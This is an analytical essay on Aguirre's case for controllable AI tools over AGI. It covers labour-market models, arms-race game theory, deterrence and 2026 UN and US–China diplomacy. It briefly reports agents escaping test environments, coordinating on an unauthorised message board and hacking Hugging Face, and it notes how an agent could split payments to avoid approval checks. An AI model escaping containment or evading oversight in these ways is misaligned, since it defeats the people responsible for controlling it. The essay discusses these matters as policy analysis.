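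Companies can also require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as moving money, contacting outside computers or starting a training run. An agent could then read a thousand files unsupervised but would need approval to send an email. This depends on recognising the dangerous steps. An agent that splits a large payment into many small ones, or writes code that someone else will run later, may never take a step that appears to need approval.

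Nobody had to approve the steps of the Navier–Stokes proof, because Lean checked the result. A person still had to confirm that the theorem in Lean was the one mathematicians had asked about, but that meant reading a short statement instead of 130 billion tokens. This is close to the composite system Aguirre wants, in which people can trust a simple component without having to trust the powerful ones. The office manager could use the same approach to check the sums on her invoices, but not to decide whether an email will offend a supplier.

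## Whether tools can deliver the gains without replacing workers

Tools that stay under human control can still put people out of work. If five clerks with a good invoice checker can do what six did without one, their employer may not need the sixth. Aguirre accepts this, but argues on economic grounds that tools would leave most people with work worth paying for, while AGI would not.

Aguirre argues that companies want AGI rather than better tools because it can "one-for-one, replace workers". If a clerk costs $60,000 a year to employ, a tool that makes her 20% more productive is worth about $12,000 a year to her employer, while a system that does her whole job is worth up to $60,000. Labour costs are a large part of the roughly $100 trillion world economy, so replacing even a fraction of workers would bring in trillions of dollars a year.

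In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre expects tools to provide almost everything people want from AI, though he expects some cures to take longer. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind and who thought models of GPT-4's size could already power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". Aguirre still expects tools to displace a great many workers over a period of years. He claims wages would nevertheless hold up, relying on modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and his co-authors.

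### A ten-task economy

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) treats all work as a set of small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to do them. It assumes that people can do every task, while machines can do only the easier ones at first and harder ones over time.

A simple example shows how automation can raise wages. Suppose each unit of output requires one unit of each of ten tasks, and each worker can do one unit of any task. With 100 workers split evenly across the tasks, the economy produces 10 units, and each worker earns 0.1 units. If machines that cost almost nothing take over five tasks, the workers can put 20 people on each of the other five, and output doubles to 20. Nearly all of that output goes to the workers because the machines cost so little, so each earns about 0.2. When machines do nine tasks, all 100 workers do the tenth, and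 the wage rises to about 1.

Once machines can also do the tenth task, no employer will pay a worker more than the competing machine costs. If a machine does one worker's share for 0.001, the wage will be 0.001.

Machines are rarely that plentiful, so the last two columns of the table assume only 300 of them, each able to do as much as one worker.

| Tasks machines can do | Output, unlimited cheap machines | Wage | Output, 300 machines | Wage |
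|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 33 | 0.33 | 33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 100 | 1.00 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 10 | As much as people build machines for | 0.001 | 40 | 0.10 |

With 300 machines, the wage collapses once machines can do the eighth task, even though only people can do the remaining two. Those two tasks need only 80 workers. The other 20 have to work alongside the machines, where each adds no more than a machine does, and competition for jobs lowers everyone's wage to that amount. This is the same wage as in the economy with no machines, although output is four times as high.

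Labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do passes

machines ÷ (machines + workers)

which here is 300 ÷ 400, or 75%. In Korinek and Suh's own version, output can vary the mix of tasks a little, so wages start to fall somewhat before this point. In one of their examples, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

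### What makes wages rise and then fall

Wages rise at first because output needs every task, so when machines do some tasks cheaply, work on the others becomes more valuable. The example also assumes that any worker can switch to any remaining task, but a translator can't become a plumber overnight, and some people never could. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ between workers, a shrinking group of highly skilled workers earns more and more, while most workers' pay falls to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

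The later fall in wages happens because human tasks can only get so complex. If enough harder tasks always remain for people, wages can rise forever.

The wage also depends on the number of machines. With 500 machines instead of 300, handing over the eighth task would have raised the wage to 0.50. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the buildup of capital, which includes machines, power plants and factories. Their model supports Aguirre most strongly on this point, because slower automation gives the economy time to build more capital.

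But the model doesn't fully support his claim that closing the gates would give people "the productivity without the vanished human wages". That is true only if the gates close before wages peak, and the peak depends on how many tasks machines do, whether or not any one machine is an AGI. In the model, eight narrow tools doing one task each would cut the wage to 0.10, the same as one general system doing all eight.

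Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the one closest to the plan, AI quickly takes over many tasks, but people keep a long tail of others, for instance for legal reasons. Wages collapse in that scenario too, and begin to recover only around the ninth year, once capital has caught up with automation.

### Steering AI towards workers

Other economists think the kind of technology matters more than the amount. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI built to imitate people makes them easier to replace, so they lose bargaining power as well as pay. If AI instead augments people by helping them do things they couldn't do before, they can still insist on a share of the gains. He thinks businesses and governments have too much incentive to automate and wants to remove the excess, but he explicitly rejects slowing the technology down.

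Tax is one such incentive. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, a machine could cost 19% more than a worker before tax and still be cheaper after tax.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human expertise more valuable. Of the three AI tools they imagine for aircraft maintenance, one guides an untrained person through each step, so an airline no longer needs trained mechanics. Another suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who decides what to do, so the mechanic's training stays valuable. The airline may keep its planes flying equally well with either tool.

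They sort technologies into five types:

- labour-augmenting, which make workers better at their present tasks
- capital-augmenting, which make machines better at theirs
- automating, which move tasks from workers to machines
- expertise-levelling, which let less trained people do expert work
- task-creating, which give people new things to do

Only the last type is unambiguously good for workers. Computer networks, for example, gave electricians complicated new cabling to plan and install. At the paper's launch, Acemoglu said AI has great potential of this kind but warned that "this is not the direction that AI is going", according to The Hamilton Project, which published the paper.

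Acemoglu and Korinek disagree partly because they view new tasks differently. Korinek and Suh accept that technology creates new jobs, but they see each one as a new combination of the same basic mental operations. Writing prompts for a chatbot, for instance, involves defining a goal, drafting, reading and judging. A machine that can do all the basic operations can do any new job as soon as the job appears. New tasks therefore protect workers from tools with real gaps in their abilities, but they would give little protection against AGI. On this point, the two views together support Aguirre's case for tools over AGI.

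Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that AI is suited to working with people because an assistant can be useful even if it makes mistakes, while an automatic system has to be nearly flawless. This argument gets weaker as agents become more reliable.

The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can tell in advance which tools are pro-worker. Experts are paid well partly because their expertise is scarce, so a tool that spreads it helps some workers and hurts others. Gans points out that schools have the same effect, yet nobody calls universal education anti-worker. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) uses his critique to argue that government can't reliably steer technology towards workers. Gans is probably right that these effects are hard to predict, but a government doesn't need to predict them to stop taxing labour more heavily than software.

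### Jobs, productivity and pay so far

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

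1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.19

The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they already employed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mainly handed tasks over to Claude, but not in the same way where people mainly worked through tasks with it. Older workers in the second group of occupations did slightly better than others. These results are consistent with automation replacing beginners and assistance helping experts.

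The summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) does not claim to show that AI caused the gap. In a version of the analysis that covers firms present since 2018, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many people in each occupation had been to college halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education could be a rival explanation, or it could be how AI has its effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, mostly because of education, health care and public administration.

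If AI did cause part of the gap, much of that effect came from tools, because for most of this period people used AI mainly as chatbots and assistants, which count as tools under Aguirre's plan.

Trials of AI assistance mostly find that it makes people more productive. Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers randomly chosen to receive an assistant that suggested code completed about 26% more tasks, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. In a smaller trial in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed it had made them faster. Both trials used tools much weaker than those of late 2026.

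A software company gave an AI assistant in stages to more than 5,000 customer-support staff. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. Yet the payroll data show employers hiring fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI. Both findings can be true because if a tool makes each beginner 25% more productive, four can do the work of five. Whether the employer still wants the fifth depends on how much more work its customers will pay for, which none of these trials measured.

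Labour's share of American income has also fallen substantially over the past four and a half decades, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. The decline began long before generative AI, so it doesn't by itself show how much AI has added to it. Wages can still rise as labour's share falls. In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" simulation, they keep rising while the share shrinks a little.

### What a compute cap can separate

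Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computation a machine needs to perform them, so a limit on computation could in theory stop automation at a chosen point. Aguirre's limit is far too high for that. Joseph Carlsmith judged in a 2020 report, which Korinek and Suh cite, that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain. One H100 chip provides that much, and the speed cap allows 100,000 times more. A cap low enough to protect most office jobs this way would outlaw ordinary AI services.

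The cap on training is more relevant, since it limits what any one model can learn to do. But a company can train many specialised models below the cap, and together they could cover most of an office's tasks.

The same model can also assist one customer's workers and replace another's. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business uses through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of uses on its chat website. By November, it classed 52% of website conversations as augmentation and 45% as automation. The computation used to train Claude was the same for both kinds of customer.

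These measures can also change for reasons unrelated to work. Measured automation through the programming interface fell sharply in early 2026, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic classified workflows.

Even a perfect classification would describe only the person using the tool. A manager who writes an advertisement with Claude and revises it five times counts as augmented, but the copywriter she would otherwise have hired doesn't appear in the data. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction between automation and augmentation conceptually vague and insufficiently tested. It mentions Jeff Bezos's reinvention of the bookshop as a standard example of augmentation, though many booksellers would not call it that.

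Aguirre's liability rules would do more than his caps to encourage employers to assist workers rather than replace them. Suppose a hospital could replace a worker paid $60,000 a year with an autonomous agent that costs $20,000. If strict liability added $45,000 a year in expected damages and insurance, the agent would cost $65,000, so the hospital would keep the worker and buy a tool. For an agent that checks invoices, the expected damages might be only $500, so the clerk would still lose her job. Liability protects jobs where mistakes hurt outsiders, which aren't necessarily the jobs most at risk.

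Governments could instead reserve particular tasks for people. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies may want human judges, priests and lawmakers long after machines can do the work, and call these "nostalgic jobs". Enough of them would keep labour scarce and wages growing. Reserving tasks directly limits the share that machines do, which is what matters in the model, and it works however little computation the machines need.

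### The growth that people would give up

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, holding back automation means slower economic growth. The economy grows about 2% a year under business as usual, while with full automation growth settles at 18% a year. After 20 years at those rates, the economy would be about 1.5 times its starting size under business as usual and 27 times with full automation.

They also simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. The government changes nothing until year 14 of a 20-year path to AGI. The loss of output is small at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost all the output it could have had. Webb's view that existing models could drive decades of growth fits the early part of this path, but the later loss remains.

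The 18% depends heavily on one assumption, that a unit of capital working without people produces half its own value each year. Korinek and Suh subtract 0.1 for wear and 0.04 for people's impatience to consume, then divide by 2, which reflects how reluctant people are to put off consumption:

(0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 18% a year

If capital produced only 0.2 of its value, growth would be 3%, hardly more than business as usual.

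When Korinek and Suh let machines take over research as well as production, technology improves faster and faster, and output in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. Wages then rise too, even after an earlier collapse. When they instead add a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, growth eventually stops and wages fall. They don't combine the two, so we can't determine from their work which effect would be stronger.

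Acemoglu, who is sceptical of large gains from AI, estimated in 2024 that it would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. If he is right, a cap would reduce productivity growth very little. However, he based the estimate on studies of what the language models of 2023 could do, and current agents can do far more. The estimate also doesn't cover AGI.

Another objection is that full automation is inevitable. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize to automate work, argued in 2025 that those who adopt it will outcompete those who don't, and that augmentation is only a stage on the way. Their argument describes well what companies do when the law allows it, as the move from tools to agents suggests. It is weaker if a rule binds every company in a market, because a firm that keeps its workers would then have no fully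 automated domestic rivals. Foreign rivals could still undercut it unless the rule covered imports.

### Taxes, ownership funds and income support

Aguirre thinks governments will probably need some form of universal basic income or universal basic assets even if they never allow AGI. In Keep the Future Human he also suggests "data dignity", which would pay royalties to people whose work trained the models, and public funds that own shares in AI companies. He hopes the culture will shift towards valuing work that is hard to automate, such as care.

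The ten-task economy illustrates how large a tax redistribution might require. With 300 machines and eight automated tasks, workers earn 10 of the 40 units of output and machine owners get 30. Restoring every worker to the peak wage of 0.33 would require taxing the owners at 78%. If there are instead 3,000 machines that can do all ten tasks, output is 310, the owners get 300, and an 8% tax is enough. Korinek likewise proposes using part of the extra output to compensate labour, in his lecture slides in JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024).

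If AGI produced such abundance and governments shared it, workers could be better off than they would be with tools and good wages, which is a problem for Aguirre's economic case. His objection has to be about power. Owners who no longer need workers have less reason to agree to the tax, as Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power implies, while wages from useful work don't depend on anyone's generosity in the same way. Aguirre also doubts that the owners would stay in control of an AGI.

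The sums below are rough, and assume 270 million American adults and an economy of $32 trillion.

| Measure | Assumption | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income from taxes | Taxes raise a tenth of national output | $11,900 |
| Public ownership fund | The fund owns a tenth of AI companies worth $10 trillion and pays out 4% | $150 |
| Data royalties | AI companies pay out a tenth of $300 billion in revenue | $110 |

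Only tax-funded payments could soon replace a large part of lost wages. Governments could start them within a year or two, but a later government could cut them. A tax on automation would require officials to tell whether AI is replacing workers or assisting them. Judging by Anthropic's data, that is hard even with access to users' conversations with the AI. A tax on profits or consumption would avoid this problem.

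An ownership fund pays little at first but grows with the industry. If AI companies were worth $100 trillion because they had taken over most work, a fund that owned a tenth of them would pay each person $1,500 a year, and one that owned half would pay $7,400. People would also have votes as shareholders, giving them some influence that a benefit doesn't provide. The government has to buy or take the shares before their price reflects the gains.

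Royalties are the least promising source of income. They would depend on how much a person had written or drawn, so a driver or cleaner who lost a job might get nothing. They would also encourage companies to train on text generated by other models.

Because the simulations differ so much, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) stresses that policy must be adaptive. A government could, for instance, start building up a fund and pass a law now that triggers payments automatically if labour's share of income falls by five percentage points. Aguirre notes that only some governments could tax AI companies to finance such a fund. A country that loses its call centres to software from California has no AI profits to tax. He mentions a fund owned jointly by all humans as a more radical answer.

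## Whether racing to AGI makes the racers less secure

Even if tools could provide most of the economic benefits, a government might build AGI for fear that a rival would get it first. Aguirre thinks acting on this fear would make the government less safe. If AGI could give one country power over all the others, the others would have a strong reason to attack before that country built it. If they didn't attack, he expects the winner would be unable to control its AGI.

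### Four ways a race could end

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that a race to AGI has only four possible endings:

- The racers agree to stop, or an outside force stops them.
- One side builds AGI first and uses it to stop the others.
- The racers destroy each other's capacity to continue.
- Several sides keep going and reach superintelligence at about the same time.

He wants an agreement, and argues that without one the race ends in war or loss of control.

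Building AGI first isn't enough to win, because rivals will soon have it too unless the leader stops them. Stopping them would probably take overwhelming military or cyber power. Aguirre dismisses the idea that an AGI might persuade them to stop as "magical thinking". He expects a rival that foresees this defeat to try to steal the system or, failing that, to destroy it. It might begin by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories. But each side would believe its survival was at stake, so he thinks the attacks would continue until the racers could no longer build AI or could no longer attack. Between nuclear powers, that probably means a catastrophic war.

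If several sides reach superintelligence together, in their hurry they will have skipped the careful work needed to control it, and the AI systems will end up with the power. If the racers somehow keep control, hostile governments will each command enormously powerful systems, and Aguirre again expects war.

### Gaps in the argument

The list isn't quite complete. The racers might lose interest if AGI turns out to be less decisive or much harder to build than they think. Or they might reach AGI and stop there, deterring one another as nuclear powers have for decades. Aguirre leaves out this second possibility because he expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short.

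The argument that fear would lead to war is weaker than Aguirre suggests. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, although a few prominent people urged it to threaten to do so. The Soviet Union didn't attack American laboratories either. It stole important parts of the design and tested a bomb in August 1949. Theft is one of the responses he predicts, but no war followed.

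A rival would attack only if it believed AGI would be decisive, noticed the project in time, expected the attack to work, and preferred the risk of nuclear war to coming second. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines might doubt that any AI could disarm it. If each of the four conditions had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of an attack would be

0.7^4 ≈ 24%

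These odds are invented, but war doesn't have to be nearly certain for the race to be a terrible gamble.

Aguirre's claim that racing undermines safety has some support from theory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can give up some safety for speed. The danger can rise with the number of teams and with their hostility to each other. It also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting corners could put it ahead. Inspections could therefore make a race more dangerous if they show who is leading, though they would help end it if they confirm that both sides have stopped.

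### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), but they start from the racers' own assumptions. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually believe it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If governments are rational and understand this, China has a strong reason to stop the United States from succeeding, by force if necessary, and that reason grows with the size of the advantage.

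Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to increase the risk of losing control of AI and to threaten liberal democracy. A government normally depends on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Whoever controlled a superintelligence would need few of them, even in a country that had raced in order to protect democracy.

Some describe the race to AGI as a "trust dilemma", in which each country would prefer to stop if it were confident that the other had stopped too.

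The argument doesn't apply to people who reject its assumptions. Someone who expects AGI to matter as much as electricity, but not to decide wars, can want to win the race without expecting anyone to start a war over AGI. But that person also has less reason to accept a serious risk of catastrophe to finish a year earlier.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, but it relies on threats instead of the treaty Aguirre wants. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

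They argue that any country trying to build superintelligence is vulnerable to sabotage. A rival could begin with spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' computers and power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Since no country could expect to finish unhindered, none would try. They call this form of deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To keep any attacks limited, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centres far from cities.

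If this works, the threat alone is enough, and the racers don't have to destroy anything. The result would be close to an agreement to stop that the racers enforce themselves.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), three RAND analysts doubt that it would work and question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to come before the event it is meant to prevent. The victim might respond to such a preventive strike with force.

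Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't reliably see how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellites can find a data centre but can't detect a better algorithm. Governments may also have very little time to react. OpenAI put its Navier–Stokes agents to work only four days after it began training the model behind them. Once a country has copied a model's weights to several safe places, destroying the data centre that produced them achieves much less.

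Poor information can also cause attacks on projects that weren't a threat. Suppose each of two countries has a 5% chance a year of mistaking ordinary AI development for a bid for dominance. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information. They may be right about the early steps, since a government that wrongly spoils a training run does fairly little damage. Bombing a data centre by mistake is much harder to undo. The chip controls Aguirre proposes would also help, because a country that could see its rival's meters would have less reason to guess.

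### The case for racing

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises the US Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. This was the first of its recommendations. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI its highest priority for defence supplies.

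Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the military case that June in *Situational Awareness*. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology two or three decades ahead defeated a large Iraqi army with few losses. He argued that superintelligence could produce an equally large gap within a few years. An authoritarian government that built it first might use it to make its rule permanent at home and impose it abroad, and democracies can't prevent that by stopping unilaterally.

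He also thought a long lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two weeks ahead, could spend some of that time on safety.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested how a winner could stop the others. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build powerful AI quickly and limit its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use its military advantage as a threat and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that joined. He expected that eventually even its adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete. This is more plausible than an AGI persuading China to surrender, but China might attack or speed up before the coalition was strong enough to make the offer.

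Racers also doubt that anyone can verify a halt. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. AI research would be easier to hide, because much of it looks like ordinary software work. But the convention had no inspection system, so the Soviet programme mainly shows the risk of relying on promises without verification.

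According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. He also thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. If he is right about the chips, the United States could slow down for some time and still be ahead in hardware. But the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public closed models by only about three months, so the lead in models would allow at most three months of extra caution.

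The racers are right that a rival could build AGI first if they stopped alone. Aguirre's plan allows for this by having the United States warn that it might lift its pause if other countries refused to join. Aguirre and the racers disagree mainly about how dangerous the race is compared with losing it.

### The race as a two-player game

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or stop. Winning is worth 100, losing to the rival is worth −100, and a catastrophe is worth −900 to each country. If both stop, each gets 0. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if one country races, and q the chance if both do. We can expect q to be higher, because a close race leaves less time for safety. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each wins half the time, so each gets 0 on average.

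A country's expected results are then:

- racing alone: 100 × (1 − p) − 900p = 100 − 1,000p
- stopping while the rival races: −100 × (1 − p) − 900p = −100 − 800p
- racing while the rival races: −900q

| Chance of catastrophe | Race alone | Stop while the rival races | Both race | Both stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, q = 8% | 50 | −140 | −72 | 0 | Race, whatever the rival does |
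| p = 20%, q = 25% | −100 | −260 | −225 | 0 | Do what the rival does |
| p = 20%, q = 50% | −100 | −260 | −450 | 0 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

In the top row, a country does better by racing whether its rival stops (50 against 0) or races (−72 against −140). So both race and each gets −72, although each would get 0 if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to stop won't last, because each side gains by breaking it.

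Inspections can change that if they find a cheat early enough for the other side to rejoin the race on equal terms. Suppose they do so with probability d. The cheat then expects

50 × (1 − d) − 72d = 50 − 122d

This is negative once d exceeds 41%. Even fairly unreliable inspections could therefore make cheating unprofitable, but late detection would be of little use.

In the middle row, neither country wants to race alone. Each races only because it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on what each can verify about the other. If a country puts the chance that its rival is secretly racing at r, stopping gives it −260r and racing gives it −100 − 125r. Stopping is better as long as r is below 74%, so the country doesn't need conclusive evidence that its rival has stopped. The threshold is much lower when p is closer to 10%. At p = 11% and q = 15%, a country should stop only if r is below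 16%.

In the bottom row, a race between two countries is so dangerous that each would rather lose to its rival than take part. If both governments see the danger, they don't need a treaty to avoid the race.

The game changes when one racer is fairly safe but two are not. At p = 5% and q = 20%, racing alone is worth 50, letting the rival win is worth −140, and racing against each other is worth −180. Each country therefore wants to be the only one racing. A government could gain by convincing its rival that it will never stop, but if both try this, they may end up racing each other, which is the worst result.

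### Which beliefs the argument needs

With these values, a country wants to race alone only if p is below 10%. It wants to race against a racing rival only if

q < (1 + 8p) ÷ 9

When p is 20%, the limit for q is about 29%. Aguirre's strongest claim, that nobody can win and every racer would do better to stop, therefore holds only if the chance of catastrophe when both sides race is high. The weaker claim, that both would do better with a verified halt, holds for any q above zero, because −900q is then worse than 0. His plan depends only on the weaker claim and on inspections good enough to keep both sides from cheating.

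The risk of war matters a great deal here. Take the top row and add a separate 10% chance that the race leads to a catastrophic war, whether one country races or both do. Then

p = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

and q rises to about 17%. Neither country now wants to race alone, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a problem of trust. This is Katzke and Futerman's argument in numbers. A government that thinks it can control AGI may still have good reason to stop if it believes others would fight to prevent it.

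An unequal race is harder to end by agreement. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time. If both sides race, the leader's expected payoff is 60 × (1 − q) − 900q, which is above 0 when q is less than 6.25%. An American government confident in both its lead and its engineers could therefore reasonably refuse a halt that China would accept.

Governments can also disagree about the danger. If one believes the top row and the other believes the middle row, the optimist races whatever the other does, and the pessimist then races too. A government that regards losing as being as bad as extinction will always race if its rival does, but even it won't want to race alone if p is above 10%.

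Aguirre cites the end of the Cold War as an example of beliefs changing. In a footnote to Keep the Future Human, he writes that the superpowers reduced their arsenals after realising that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did declare in 1985 that a nuclear war could not be won, and large cuts followed. But the Soviet Union also had a failing economy and a new leader, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included on-site inspections. Nuclear weapons had also destroyed two cities by then, whereas governments would have to accept the danger of AGI without a comparable example.

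### An Apollo programme for secure systems

Instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI, Aguirre wants the US government to fund an "Apollo project" for AI that is controllable, secure and trustworthy. Keep the Future Human gives four examples of what it could include:

- security features in AI chips, and the infrastructure to manage them
- formal verification, so that engineers can prove that a system has an off switch, for instance
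- software that is verifiably secure, with AI tools rewriting existing programs across the country
- investment in AI for science, run by the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health

The chip programme matters most for ending a race, because it would give each side the evidence it needs about the other. It would have to begin years before a treaty, since manufacturers would need that time to design locked chips and replace old ones.

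Secure software would make a country harder to attack with any kind of AI, so it would be worth having with or without a treaty. But verifying the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel, which runs on most servers, would take about 92,000 person-years at the pace of the seL4 proof (about 435 lines of code per person-year). AI could greatly reduce this work, judging by the 17 hours GPT-6 Astra needed to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof. Someone would still have to specify what "secure" means for each program.

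Aguirre also argues that AI in weapons and command systems must be trustworthy, which current AI is not. A general gains little from being the first to have a system he can't rely on. But better software and science won't do much to reassure a government that is convinced its rival will soon have an obedient superintelligence. The programme is an alternative to racing only if the rival also stops, or if AGI is less decisive than the racers believe.

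### The United Nations meetings of September 2026

The UN's scientific panel on AI described a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In the UN General Assembly debate of September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it.

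On September 21, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory testing before companies release models, independent evaluation, and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models pass capability thresholds. Aguirre's plan includes a similar agency, but the declaration doesn't propose a cap or any binding limit. The Dutch prime minister signed, which matters because ASML is a Dutch company. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), the number of countries had risen to 26 by September 25, still without the United States or China.

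President Trump addressed the General Assembly the day after the declaration. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said he wouldn't stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called earlier that day for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks.

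On September 23, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned at the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The heads of the two leading American AI companies asked for more cooperation than their government wanted. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align and monitor them. He proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop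 biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models.

China presented itself as a supporter of international rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and called on countries to avoid an arms race and ensure that humans make the final decision over military AI. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports no offer from him to limit Chinese training runs or admit inspectors. He criticised exclusive technological "small circles" and argued that countries have a right to choose their own AI technology. China would therefore probably resist a cap that depended on American export controls, though it might consider one it had helped design.

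Aguirre welcomed the week's appeals but wanted "practical solutions". The licensing, liability and market exclusion he demanded don't require a treaty, so the countries that signed the declaration could adopt them without waiting for the US and China.

### Talks between the United States and China

Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. In late September he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. *China and U.S. agree to establish AI safety channel* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought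 its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

A channel like this could stop an accident or an act of sabotage from becoming a war. In the game, lowering the risk of catastrophe makes racing slightly more attractive, but that is hardly a reason to do without the channel.

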